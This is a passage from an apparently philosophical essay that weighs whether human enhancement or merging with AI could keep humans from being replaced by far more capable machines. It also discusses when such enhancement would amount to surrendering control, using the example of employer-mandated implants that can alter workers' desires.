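Alexander doubts that enhancement would let humans keep up with AI. People have never merged with their tools, he says, even though surgeons could implant swords in their arms. Merging with an AI, unlike adding a calculator to one's head, would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period of useful collaboration with AI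 to end before merging becomes possible. If he is right, enhancement is an alternative to replacement only as long as nobody builds machines far more capable than enhanced humans.

A defender of the surrender argument would have little reason to object if people freely changed themselves and still governed themselves afterwards, because they would not have surrendered control to anyone. The defender would have reason to object if workers had to accept an implant to keep their jobs, and the company that made it could change their desires with a software update. Those workers might look more human than any upload, but the company would control their future.
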